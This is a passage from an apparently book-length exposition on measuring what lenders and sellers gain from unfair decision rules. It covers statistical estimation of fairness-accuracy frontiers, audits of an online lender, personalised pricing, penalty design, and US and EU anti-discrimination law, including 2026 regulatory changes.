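- On the first part, estimate p(x, s), the probability of repayment for each context and group. If the fair rule must be group-blind, also estimate p(x), which ignores group, and q(x), the probability of belonging to group A given the context.
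- On the second part, find the best rule with and without the constraint. Without it, the rule approves everyone whose estimated probability is above the usual cut-off. Under demographic parity, the analyst increases the threshold correction λ from Menon and Williamson's formula until the approval rates are equal.
- On the third part, apply both rules to the same people. The estimated gain is the average payoff under the unconstrained rule minus the average under the fair one.
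- Report a confidence interval for the difference.

The second loan example shows how wide that interval can be. Suppose the analyst has already found the best group-aware and group-blind rules, and scores them on 2,000 new applicants whose outcomes she knows. The rules disagree only about weak applicants in A, who make up a quarter of the total. The group-aware lender earns 1 from 84% of them and loses 4 on the other 16%. Averaged over all applicants, the difference between the rules is 0.05 per applicant, with a standard deviation of 0.92. The standard error is 0.92/√2,000, or about 0.021, so a 95% interval extends about 0.04 in each direction. Over all 2,000 applicants, the gain is 100, give or take 80. Narrowing the interval to 0.005 per applicant in each direction, or 10 per 2,000 applicants, would take a sample of about 130,000.

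The analyst can get a narrower interval by scoring the rules with estimated probabilities instead of actual repayments. Every weak applicant in A then counts as a gain of 0.2, and the interval shrinks to about 8 in each direction. But the interval is reliable only if the model's estimates are accurate. If these applicants repay with probability 0.80 instead of the estimated 0.84, the true gain is zero, and the analyst could not tell this from the interval.

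The lender also often lacks the outcomes most important to the calculation. The group-blind lender in this example refuses all weak applicants, so it never learns whether those in A would have repaid. It could find out by lending to some of them at random, at an average loss of 0.15 per loan. A thousand such loans would cost 150, more than group information earns on 2,000 applicants, but the lender could use the results for years.

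### Scoring a rule on the data that chose it

When the analyst scores rules on the same records she used to choose them, the estimated gain can't be negative, because the unconstrained search includes the fair rule. Errors in the data can therefore make a gain appear where none exists, with no estimated losses to offset it on average.

Suppose that in some context, applicants from both groups repay with probability 0.8, so their true payoff is zero and group information is worthless. An analyst has 25 records from each group. She picks the decision that looks best for each group, picks the single decision that looks best for both together, and compares the separate decisions with the single one on those same 50 records. On average, she will find that group information is worth about 0.045 per applicant, almost its true value in the second loan example. With 2,500 records from each group,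 this false gain would be about a tenth as large.

Scoring the rules on new records removes the bias, because a group that was lucky in the first sample is no more likely than any other to be lucky in the second. The estimate can then be negative. The bias returns if the analyst reports negative estimates as zero, or tries 200 models and reports the one that does best on the new records. This method also measures only the gain from the rules the analyst found, which may be smaller than the gain from the best rules.

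### When separate models harm a small group

A decision maker who knows the true probabilities can't lose by learning a person's group, but one who has to estimate them can. Suppose a lender has made 12 past loans to strong applicants in B, who repay with probability 0.86 in the second loan example. If it relies only on those 12 loans, it refuses all strong applicants in B whenever nine or fewer were repaid, which happens 23% of the time. A group-blind model that also uses data on hundreds of strong applicants from A would almost certainly approve them, which is the right decision. With 120 past loans in B instead of 12, the chance of wrongly refusing them falls to about 3%.

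Wang and colleagues extend their benefit-of-splitting to this situation. They train one blind model and two separate ones, and compare the true error of the worst-served group under each approach. The difference is negative if separate models do harm. For models that answer yes or no, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ it lies between

½ × (larger disagreement rate) − T − 3e − Ω

and

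(smaller disagreement rate) + Ω.

A group's disagreement rate is the share of its members about whom the two separate models disagree. T is the total variation distance between the two samples' contexts, and e is the separate models' average error on the training data. Ω allows for limited data:

Ω = 4 × √([2D ln(6n) + 2 ln(8/δ)] / n),

where n is the number of records in the smaller group and D is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the models are.

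These bounds show which factors matter, but they are too loose to settle most practical cases. A linear rule with ten features has a D of 11. With 8,000 records in the smaller group and 95% confidence, Ω is about 0.70, on a scale where the error can't exceed 1. Reducing Ω to 0.05 would take about 2.4 million records. The lower bound has a further problem if the features are continuous. Two samples will hardly ever contain exactly the same context, so T equals 1.

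The result also depends on the kind of model. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, one group's scores cluster around −10, and its members succeed if they score above −10. The other group's scores cluster around 10, and its members succeed if they score below 10. A blind rule with a single cut-off misjudges at least half of one group, but a blind rule that accepts everyone between −10 and 10 is right about nearly everybody. An analyst who tries only single cut-offs would attribute to group membership an improvement that a better blind model could also achieve.

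Wang and colleagues tested this on real data from 40 datasets in OpenML, a public repository. In each dataset, they treated the first yes-or-no feature as the protected attribute, whatever it recorded, and kept between 8,000 and 10,000 records per group. They then compared blind and separate models, first with logistic regression and then with small decision trees.

Separate models brought little benefit wherever the two groups' best models were similar. In the two datasets where the best models differed but the contexts were similar, the benefit was large, as the theory predicts. The theory makes no clear prediction when both the models and the contexts differ. In the datasets of this kind, separate logistic regressions always helped, but the benefit with decision trees was sometimes small. This fits the researchers' conjecture that a flexible blind model can use the context to apply the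 right group's pattern.

The experiment provides little evidence about small groups, because every group had thousands of members, or about profit, because it compares errors in the worst-served group.

### Estimating the whole frontier

Liang and colleagues' fairness-accuracy frontier is the set of pairs of group losses that no feasible rule dominates. They derived it for a population whose distribution is known. *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Liu and Molinari, 2024) shows how to estimate the frontier from a sample and test claims about it.

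The method works because the set of achievable loss pairs is convex. The analyst puts a weight on each group's average loss and finds the rule with the smallest weighted total. This minimum defines a straight line that no achievable pair can lie beyond. Repeating this for all weights, including negative ones, produces enough lines to enclose the set exactly. In practice, the analyst estimates the loss each decision would cause each group in each context, picks the decision with the smaller weighted loss for every person, and averages the results.

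One of these calculations weights each group by its share of applicants and uses minus the lender's payoff as the loss. The smallest weighted loss is then minus the highest profit the lender can earn from its inputs. The value of group information is the amount this profit rises when group is added to the inputs.

As the sample grows, the errors in the estimated boundary approach a joint normal distribution, which allows formal tests. In an American disparate impact case, an employer may defend a hiring practice as a business necessity. The challenger must then show that the defence fails, or that another practice would meet the same need with less disparity. Liu and Molinari treat the second argument as a claim that the employer's rule lies off the frontier, and provide a test for it. They also test whether excluding an input is best, and estimate how far a rule is from the fairest point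 on the frontier.

The tests require bounded losses, a random sample with known outcomes, and no large block of people for whom approval and refusal lead to almost the same loss. The last condition can fail when features have only a few possible values, so Liu and Molinari suggest adding a little random noise to those features.

A result that holds as samples grow may be a poor guide when a group has only 30 members in the data. In *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025, revised October 2026), Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney derive errors for samples of a given size. They assume that the outcome is a linear function of d features plus noise, with different coefficients β in each group, and that everyone must get the same linear formula. A planner puts weight λ on group A's average squared error and 1 − λ on group B's. They ask how much worse the formula estimated from data will be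 than the best formula for those weights.

If the features have the same unit spread in both groups, the excess error is at most a constant times

d × [λ²σ_A²/n_A + (1 − λ)²σ_B²/n_B] + d × λ²(1 − λ)² × (1/n_A + 1/n_B) × ‖β_A − β_B‖²,

where n is the number of records in each group and σ² is the variance of its noise. The bound assumes that extreme feature values are rare and that the features aren't almost redundant. When the features are normally distributed and the coefficients bounded, no other method can improve on its worst case by more than a constant factor.

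The first part of the error comes from not knowing the coefficients, and the second from not knowing how the features are distributed. A lender with many applications but few repayment records can learn the feature distribution from the applications. Its best approach is then to estimate each group's coefficients separately and combine them using that distribution. This removes the second part of the error, so what remains doesn't depend on how different the groups are.

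A planner can also use the formula to decide how many records to collect from each group. If λ is 0.75 and the noise is equal, the first part is smallest with three records from A for every one from B. The second part is smallest with equal numbers. A planner who doesn't know the distribution of the features should therefore sample more evenly when the groups differ greatly, even if she cares more about one of them.

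Estimation errors can also shift losses from one group to the other while the average loss hardly changes. Suppose there is a single feature with an average square of 1, the right coefficient is 1 for A and 0 for B, and the groups have equal weight. The best common coefficient is 0.5. If the estimate is 0.55, A's squared error falls by 0.0475 and B's rises by 0.0525, but the average rises by only 0.0025, so reporting only the average would hide most of the change for each group. Fallah and colleagues study a version in which the planner knows how the features vary and they vary equally in all directions. They prove that the chance of a given group benefiting in this way approaches at least one half as the sample grows.

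They also bound the error for all weights at once, at a rate of roughly √(d/n) for each group. The same guarantee therefore holds even if a planner looks at the estimated frontier before choosing her weights. In simulations, the estimated formulas tended to correspond to less extreme weights than the planner had chosen. These results concern squared error, so the rates don't translate directly into a lender's profit.

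### The best achievable trade-off from soft labels

An analyst may also want to know whether a fair rule is less accurate because fairness and accuracy really conflict or because the training method is poor. Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, estimate the lowest error that any group-aware rule could reach at each level of fairness. Their method needs each person's group and a soft label c, the probability that the person has a good outcome, but doesn't use the features.

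The best guess about someone with a soft label c of 0.9 is wrong 10% of the time, so without a constraint, the lowest possible error rate is the average of min(c, 1 − c). Under demographic parity, each group's threshold moves away from ½ by an amount inversely proportional to the group's share of the population, as in Sakata and Fukuchi's classifier, and λ sets the size of the shift. The method estimates these shares on one sample, then measures the error rate and the gap in acceptance rates on another. It adjusts λ by repeatedly halving the range of possible values until the gap reaches the desired size. A version with unequal costs would suit a lender. In the loan examples, refusing someone costs the lender c and approving them costs 4(1 − c).

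Sharma and colleagues prove that the estimates approach the true values as the samples grow, provided that the soft labels are exact and spread smoothly, with no large block of people sharing a value. To guarantee an error rate within one percentage point with 95% confidence, their proof requires about 860,000 soft labels in the scoring sample alone, though fewer may be enough in practice. The guarantee also holds only for a λ fixed in advance, whereas the search chooses λ from the data.

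The researchers tested the method on simulated data, on images that many people had labelled, and on the Adult census data, where a logistic regression supplied the soft labels. Their estimated error was lower than that of three existing methods for training fair classifiers, and it varied least between runs. A fourth method often gave a lower figure for demographic parity, but it computes a different bound, which may be lower than any rule can achieve.

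The Adult test shows the method's main weakness for analyzing real decisions. When soft labels come from a model, the method estimates the trade-off that would be best if the model's probabilities were correct. If everyone succeeds with probability 0.7 but an overconfident model predicts 0.9, the estimated minimum error is 10% when the true minimum is 30%. A gap between a lender's rule and the estimated optimum may therefore come from errors in the model.

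### Profits by race and sex at an online lender

Few outsiders have had the data to make such estimates for a commercial lender. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, had more of it than most. A large American online platform gave them records of 79,251 three-year personal loans from 2019, including every variable that its risk model used. Software made all the approval and pricing decisions without using race or sex. American law bars such lenders from collecting these attributes, so the platform estimated race from surnames and locations and sex from first names.

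The audit uses a test that goes back to Becker. If a lender prices every loan correctly for its risk, loans to different groups should earn similar returns. A higher return from one group suggests that its members paid too much for the risk they posed. The researchers measured the annual internal rate of return, which is the interest rate at which the present value of the repayments equals the amount lent.

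| Borrowers | Annual return to the lender |
|---|---|
| Black | 7.7% |
| White, Hispanic and Asian | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Men | 8.3% |
| Women | 9.1% |

Black borrowers and men therefore got relatively good prices for their risk. They were among the riskiest groups, and the lender was aiming for higher returns from them, so a willingness to accept lower returns on safer loans would not explain the result. To test whether these borrowers were better at shopping around, Coots and colleagues used 125,345 later applications to estimate what the lender would have earned if every approved applicant had accepted the first offer, and found the same pattern.

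The best explanation they found is an error in the risk forecasts. The platform withheld its risk scores, so the researchers trained a blind model on the same variables. This model underestimated defaults among Black borrowers and slightly overestimated them among women. The platform's prices suggest the same errors, since at any given interest rate Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers, and women less often than men.

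Adding race and sex to the model corrected these errors. With the corrected forecasts, the approval rate would fall by 3 percentage points for Black applicants and 0.5 for men, and rise by 1.5 for women. Average interest rates would rise by 0.8 points for Black borrowers and 0.3 for men. Yet the model's AUC increased only from 0.665 to 0.667, well within the margin of error, so AUC may barely change even when a correction affects one group considerably.

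None of this shows what the platform intended. A blind model can misjudge a group because the permitted variables leave out something relevant, such as relatives who can help in a bad month. A lender that deliberately charged more to people who were unlikely to shop around could produce similar gaps in returns. American courts don't accept that pricing strategy as a justification, so the profit test has some legal force whatever the motive. But the test can't detect a lender that turns away minority applicants at random and prices the remaining loans fairly.

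The gaps in returns also don't measure the lender's gain from using race and sex. In the second loan example, the blind lender earns 0.5 on each loan in A and 0.3 on each loan in B, but the whole gain comes from weak applicants in A. The blind lender refuses these applicants, so they don't appear in its returns. To estimate the online platform's gain, we would need to know how many applicants would accept the new prices and how much the loans to newly approved people would earn.

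### Who gains from a ban on price differences

In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, unequal returns come from a lender that misjudges its customers. By contrast, Strack and Yang (2025), in *Non-Discriminatory Personalized Pricing*, study a monopolist that knows exactly what each customer is willing to pay and costs to serve. Without a ban on discrimination, it charges every customer worth serving the most they are willing to pay, which leaves them no surplus. The ban requires that, among customers with the same cost, the distribution of prices be the same in both groups.

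The seller then has a matching problem, in which it pairs each customer from one group with one from the other and charges both the same price. If the groups are equally large, the price is either the lower of the pair's two values, so that both buy, or the higher, so that only one buys. Suppose the product costs nothing to make and there are four customers, two from a group with low values and two from a group with high values.

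| Customer | Value | Price without the ban | Best price under the ban | Surplus under the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-value group | 1 | 1 | 10 | 0 (doesn't buy) |
| Low-value group | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| High-value group | 5 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| High-value group | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Each group now faces one price of 4 and one of 10. The seller earns 18 instead of 20, so its gain from unfairness is 2. Half of that goes to the customer who values the product at 5 and now pays 4. The other half is lost because the customer who would have paid 1 no longer buys. Pairing the customers in order of value, 1 with 5 and 4 with 10, would earn the seller only 15.

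Strack and Yang prove that the best prices follow this pattern in general when values vary continuously and high values are relatively more common in one group. Customers with the lowest values don't buy, some in the middle keep a surplus, and those with the highest values pay all they are willing to. Either group may benefit more. A group's surplus shrinks as its share of customers grows, because the seller then fits its prices more closely to that group. If the law instead requires both groups to have the same distribution of prices paid and the same chance of buying, the high-value group gains and the low-value group loses compared with the first ban.

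The ban makes no customer in this model worse off, but only because the seller was already charging each customer the most they would pay. A real seller doesn't know exactly how much that is, so some customers with low values pay less than they would be willing to. They would lose if the ban priced them out.

The ban sometimes costs the seller nothing. Suppose serving a customer costs 2, and the customer who valued the product at 5 values it at 4 instead. The customer with a value of 1 is then not worth serving, so the seller can quote that person a price of 10 without losing a sale. Everyone else pays full value, and both groups still face prices of 4 and 10. Strack and Yang show that the seller loses profit only if, at some cost,

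share of the low-value group worth no more than their cost < total variation distance between the groups' values.

They apply this to an insurer whose customers' values follow an exponential distribution. If one group values insurance twice as highly as the other on average, the ban reduces the insurer's profit only if the low-value group's average value is more than about 3.5 times its cost. Below that ratio, the insurer can comply and still take all the surplus, so the ban helps nobody.

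### Comparing the cases

The online lender resembles the second loan example, because people with the same values of the permitted variables default at different rates depending on their group. Group information could therefore be valuable to the lender. The monopolist in Strack and Yang's model is closer to the first loan example, because it already knows each customer's value and cost. Learning the customer's group adds nothing, so the monopolist's whole loss comes from having to equalise prices.

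| Case | Does the payoff depend on group, given what the decision maker knows? | What else should determine the gain | Gain to the decision maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online loans | Yes | Applicants near the cut-off; response to new prices | The profit gaps don't give it |
| Personalised prices | No | How far the groups' values differ; how many people aren't worth serving | From zero upwards, in theory |
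| Diabetes screening | Yes, most of all for Asian patients | Patients near the cut-off | About $1.50 per person |

Of the three studies, only the diabetes study discussed earlier has a measured gain, because the researchers had outcomes for everybody and could assign a value to each decision. That gain was small even though some patients' risk estimates needed large corrections, so we can't infer the size of the platform's gain from its forecasting errors alone.

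A 2025 policy-learning study on Swiss data found that fairness adjustments barely changed the value of the policy. This can happen in at least two ways. The best unconstrained policy may already treat the groups almost equally, or it may treat them very differently while the people whose decisions change are close to the cut-off. The adjustment barely changes the policy's value in either case, so an analyst would need to know the gap between the groups before the adjustment to tell the two cases apart.

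The most useful figures missing from the loan data are repayment rates by group among applicants just below the cut-off. The platform could learn these only by lending to some of those applicants. Race and sex are also estimated, which adds further uncertainty, and Coots and colleagues note that such estimates may make racial gaps look smaller than they are. The 40 OpenML datasets have plenty of outcomes, but their groups are arbitrary and nobody has attached payoffs to the decisions.

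For personalised prices, the missing data are the distributions of how much customers in each group value a policy, among customers who cost the same to insure. An insurer could estimate these distributions if it had varied its prices at random and knew which group each customer belonged to. The share of people who buy at a given price is the share who value the policy at least that much.

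## Penalties and laws that change whether the gain can be kept

A lender gives up the gain from unfairness only if keeping it costs more. A regulator with an estimate of the gain can therefore calculate how large a penalty must be and compare that penalty with other ways of removing the gain, such as banning the use of certain data.

### How large a penalty has to be

In the first loan example, the lender approves 60% of group A and 30% of group B. Closing that gap would cost it 150, or 5 per percentage point. Suppose a regulator charges a fixed amount for each point of the gap that remains. At 4 a point, the lender pays 120 and keeps its rule. At 6 a point, keeping the rule would cost 180, so the lender closes the gap completely and pays no charge.

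This assumes that the regulator finds every violation. If it finds only one in ten, a lender that cares only about average profit expects to pay a tenth of the penalty, so the regulator has to charge more than 50 a point, or 1,500 for the full gap. Becker made the same argument about crime in 1968. The lender's total profit, however, is only 450. If the regulator can take no more than that, the penalty deters the lender only when the chance of detection is above one third. If the chance is lower, the regulator has to audit more lenders.

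Dividing the gain by the gap gives the right penalty per point only when closing each point of the gap costs the same. In the earlier example with evenly spread repayment probabilities, closing a gap of 25 points cost the lender 31.3, an average of 1.25 a point. But the first point cost almost nothing and the last cost about 2.5. A penalty of 1.25 a point therefore closes only half the gap, and a penalty of 2.5 a point is needed to close all of it.

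High penalties can also penalize lenders that treat everyone alike. If two equally creditworthy groups have 1,000 applicants each and the lender approves about half of each group, chance produces an average gap in approval rates of nearly two percentage points. A regulator can avoid charging for such gaps by setting a tolerance. With a tolerance of ten points and a penalty above 5 for each further point, the lender in the first loan example reduces its gap to exactly ten points.

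### When a penalty leaves the policy unchanged

Montaseri and Gohari study these choices in a general model. In the notation used earlier, an institution maximises

E(DU) − λ × g(Δ),

where Δ is the gap in approval rates, g is the shape of the penalty and λ its strength. The penalty doesn't have to be a fine. It can also stand for the cost of discrimination to the institution itself, such as demotivated staff.

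They call a penalty effective if it makes the institution narrow the gap at all. This happens exactly when

λ × (slope of g at the unconstrained gap) > β.

β is calculated from the people whose decisions the institution could change to narrow the gap. These are the profitable members of the favoured group and the unprofitable members of the other. The size of each person's payoff is multiplied by their group's share of the population, and β is the smallest result. In the first loan example, β is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 per applicant for a gap of 100 points. Over 2,000 applicants that comes to 500, or 5 per point, as before.

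Montaseri and Gohari applied the model to records of about 20,000 American law students, about 16% of whom were not white. The payoff for each student was their grade average minus 2.95. By the formula, a linear penalty starts to have an effect at a λ of about 0.008, where it becomes worthwhile to admit non-white students with an average of 2.9. Part of the gap remained at a λ of 0.03, and it was gone at 0.05.

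Whether a penalty can close the gap completely depends on its slope when the gap is almost zero. A linear penalty has the same slope everywhere, so a high enough λ produces exact parity. The slope of a quadratic penalty shrinks toward zero along with the gap, so no finite λ can close the gap completely.

A regulator can create a quadratic penalty without intending to. Suppose larger gaps are easier to notice, so the chance of detection rises by one percentage point for each point of the gap, and the fine is 50 per point. The expected penalty is then 0.5 times the square of the gap. The lender in the first loan example cuts its gap from 30 points to 5, because closing one more point would cost it 5 and reduce the expected penalty by only 4.5.

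### How the applicants change over time

In the second half of the model, a person's next qualification depends on their current one and on the institution's decision, but not on their group. The institution looks only one step ahead. If there is no penalty and people can move from any qualification level to any other, the two groups become alike in the long run. With a penalty, the gap between the groups can persist or grow.

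Montaseri and Gohari give an example with payoffs of −2, −1 and +2. At the start, 60% of group A and 40% of group B are at +2, and 10% of each group are at −1. Being selected harms the people at −1, as a loan might harm someone who can't afford it, and makes them more likely to fall to −2.

| Strength of a linear penalty | What the institution does | Gap in selection rates |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Ignores the penalty | Shrinks towards zero |
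| Between 0.5 and 1 | Selects people at −1 in group B | Persists and grows |
| Above 1 | Equalises selection rates | Zero throughout |

A moderate penalty is the worst of the three here, because it leads the institution to select exactly the people in group B whom selection harms. Suppose instead that selection helps people, making their qualifications more likely to rise and less likely to fall. If qualifications change one level at a time, the groups are then equally qualified in the only stable state, whatever the penalty.

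The researchers started from the law school data and generated 20 random patterns of change. In 7 of them, a moderate penalty left a larger gap than at the start. Because the patterns are invented, this doesn't show how often a penalty would backfire in practice. The groups converge by themselves because the researchers assume that people with equal qualifications have equal prospects in both groups. That assumption fails if one group has worse schools or fewer relatives who can help with money.

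### Three ways to remove the gain

A regulator can forbid the lender to use the protected attribute, forbid proxies as well, or limit the gap in approval rates. The table shows how much each measure reduces the profit of a lender that would otherwise use group data freely. In the last column, the lender also has the flag from the section on proxies, which matches an applicant's group 90% of the time.

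| Measure | First loan example | Second loan example | Second loan example, with flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on the attribute | 0 | 100 | 35 |
| Ban on the attribute and its proxies | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Equal approval rates, group data allowed | 150 | 100 | 100 |
| Equal approval rates and a ban on the attribute | 450 | 100 | 100 |

Banning the attribute removes only the value of group information. An auditor can check compliance by reading the rule, and no applicant loses a loan because the lender looked up their race or sex. But a lender with good proxies keeps most of the gain. The ban can also hurt people it is supposed to protect, such as women whom a court detains because a sex-blind score overstates their risk.

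A ban on proxies closes the loophole if the regulator can define a proxy. Banning every feature correlated with group would rule out the distinction between strong and weak applicants in the first loan example, because two thirds of the strong ones come from A. The lender would then refuse everybody and lose all 450. A ban on features that predict repayment only because they reveal group would still allow that distinction, but enforcing it requires data on both groups and outcomes, and many features are partly proxies. Banning only the proxies that a lender chose on purpose is simpler, but it misses those that a model finds during ordinary training, which are probably more common.

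A limit on disparities works no matter how the lender obtained its gain, and nobody has to prove intent or understand the model. The most serious objection is that the cheapest way to comply, a separate threshold for each group, is itself disparate treatment, because equally strong applicants from different groups can get different decisions. Complying without using group membership can cost the lender far more, as the first column of the table shows.

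Supporters can reply that a limit doesn't have to be a quota. The regulator could treat a gap as a reason to ask questions. It could then accept the gap if no rule with a smaller gap would serve the lender as well. The lender in the first loan example would pass this test and keep its 150. A lender whose gap comes from faulty records would fail, because a different rule would narrow the gap and earn more.

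### American credit law

Until 2026, American credit regulation included a test much like this. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 forbids lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status, and Congress added race, age and other grounds in 1976. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a neutral practice that disadvantaged a protected group more than others could be unlawful unless it met a legitimate business need and the lender could not reasonably meet that need as well with less disparity.

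The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) abolished this "effects test" in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published on April 22. The rule took effect on July 21, 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. Under the new text, the only protected attribute a credit scoring system may include is age, and it may not count against elderly applicants. Neutral criteria violate the regulation only if they are proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of a protected characteristic.

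Under this wording, a lender whose model finds the flag by itself can keep the 65 it earns in the second loan example. But a lender that deliberately uses the flag to approve more applicants from a disadvantaged group may be breaking the law, because it intends to give that group an advantage.

The rule also largely ends an older way of offering group-specific terms. ECOA allows special credit programmes for people who would otherwise not get loans, and for-profit lenders could reserve some of them for members of a particular group. These lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible. In August, seven agencies withdrew a 2022 statement that had encouraged such programmes, according to NCUA's *HUD Leads Interagency Rescission of 2022 Statement on Special Purpose Credit Programs* (2026).

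The CFPB bases its decision mainly on the text of ECOA. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under employment and housing statutes that refer to the effects of an action, with phrases such as "otherwise make unavailable". ECOA has no such phrase, and the original effects test rested on congressional committee reports. The CFPB also worries that lenders trying to avoid liability will take race into account when they design their policies, and that this raises constitutional problems. It also says that fear of liability may deter lenders from trying new methods that would expand access to credit.

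Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal came from individuals, and a majority of all comments opposed it. Opponents answered the textual argument by citing the Fair Housing Act's section on property loans, which also has no wording about effects but which the Supreme Court held in *Inclusive Communities* (2015) covers disparate impact. The CFPB replies that this section contains an exemption for appraisers that would be pointless if only intentional discrimination were unlawful, and that ECOA has nothing similar. Opponents also cite ECOA's rule on punitive damages, which lists the extent to which a violation was intentional as a factor. This seems to imply that some violations are unintentional, but the CFPB reads it as referring to degrees of intent.

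The opponents argue on policy grounds that intent is very hard to prove when an automated model makes the decision. They also say that the CFPB gave no example of a lender balancing its approvals by race, and that lending to one applicant doesn't have to mean refusing another. The loan examples support this last point only for a lender with enough capital, because a lender with a fixed budget can make an extra loan only by turning someone else down. In the first example, a lender with enough capital can reach parity by approving 300 more people in B without refusing anyone in A, although it loses 150.

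The National Urban League and an association of community development organisations sued the CFPB over the rule in Massachusetts on October 29, 2026. In the plaintiffs' lawyers' press release, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, Rouzer (2026) stresses that the old test covered only practices without a legitimate business justification. The suit also challenges the rule's limits on special programmes and its narrower ban on discouraging people from applying. It is the second suit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. Courts don't have to accept the CFPB's reading of the Act, and one federal appeals court allowed disparate-impact claims under the Act in 1982.

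### The Federal Trade Commission and the laws that remain

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which also enforces ECOA, stopped bringing disparate-impact claims of any kind on August 7, 2026. *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims* gives two reasons. First, Congress never authorised the agency to bring them under ECOA or under its general power to act against unfair practices. Second, almost every policy affects groups differently, so a firm can reliably protect itself from such claims only by balancing its results by race, which amounts to discrimination required by the government. The FTC also objects to the common practice of guessing race from surnames and addresses, because it has high error rates for minorities. The agency will continue to pursue intentional discrimination in lending.

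The campaign group Free Press' *The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice* rejects the first reason and argues that ECOA does give the FTC this power. The second reason depends on how much firms trust the defence of business need. If they trust it, the lender in the first loan example keeps its rule and explains it. The FTC cites writers who say that firms don't trust it and that many take the most cautious course instead. One could test this claim by comparing the approval gaps of similar lenders before and after July 2026.

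Other federal laws still cover disparate impact. LexBlog's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) notes that *Inclusive Communities* remains binding for the Fair Housing Act, which applies to most home loans, even though the housing department has proposed to repeal its disparate-impact regulation. Employment law has expressly included disparate impact since 1991. In June 2026, however, the Justice Department issued an opinion that the Constitution bars the federal government from pressuring employers into decisions motivated by race.

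Neither agency's change overrides state law. In December 2025, New Jersey adopted detailed rules on disparate impact that extend to lending. In July 2025, the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million in a case about its underwriting model. The state alleged that one of the model's inputs, the average default rate at an applicant's college, disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. A 2021 Colorado law restricts insurers' use of outside data and algorithms. The state compares the harm to a protected group with how well the data predict losses and costs, so an insurer may keep a disparity that reflects real differences in risk.

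### European law

The European Union forbids direct and indirect discrimination by race, ethnic origin or sex in employment and in the supply of goods and services. For religion, disability, age and sexual orientation, its directives cover only employment. Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage, whether or not this was intended, unless the rule has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it.

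The leading case on race is *CHEZ* (2015). A Bulgarian electricity company mounted the meters in a mainly Roma district six or seven metres above the ground, where residents could not read them, and said this prevented tampering. The Court of Justice accepted that preventing fraud was a legitimate aim, but held that the practice would be unlawful if a less restrictive method would work or if the harm to residents was out of proportion to the benefit.

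In the first loan example, the lender aims to avoid defaults. Its rule is appropriate, because strong applicants repay more often, and necessary in the sense that no rule with a smaller gap earns as much. A court would then have to weigh the lender's 150 against the disadvantage to group B, and the directives contain no formula for that. Money alone may not be enough, since in *Hill and Stapleton* (1998), a case about sex discrimination at work, the Court held that an employer can't justify discrimination solely because avoiding it would raise costs. The flexible test lets judges respond to the facts of each case, but it leaves lenders unsure in advance which gaps they may keep.

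The EU also bans insurers from charging men and women different premiums based on sex. An exception had allowed this until the EU's Court of Justice ended it in *Test-Achats* (2011). The European Commission's guidelines on the judgment still let insurers use true risk factors that are correlated with sex. A motor insurer may charge more for a powerful engine, even though more men drive such cars, but may not use a driver's height or weight as a substitute for sex.

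### Personalised prices

Laws on personalised pricing mostly require disclosure. Since 2022, EU traders have had to tell online customers when an automated system has personalised a price. New York passed a similar law in 2025, and a federal judge rejected a retailers' challenge to it that October. Disclosure would not reduce the gain of the monopolist in Strack and Yang's model, because its customers cannot buy elsewhere. If a seller has competitors, disclosure may persuade some customers to shop around.

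Since 1995, California has banned businesses from charging different prices for services based on a customer's sex, unless the difference reflects the time, difficulty or cost of the work. Strack and Yang analyse a similar ban, which also covers only price differences between customers who cost the same to serve. But in their model, a ban on using an attribute such as sex would not change the monopolist's profit, and only a rule about the resulting prices could reduce it.
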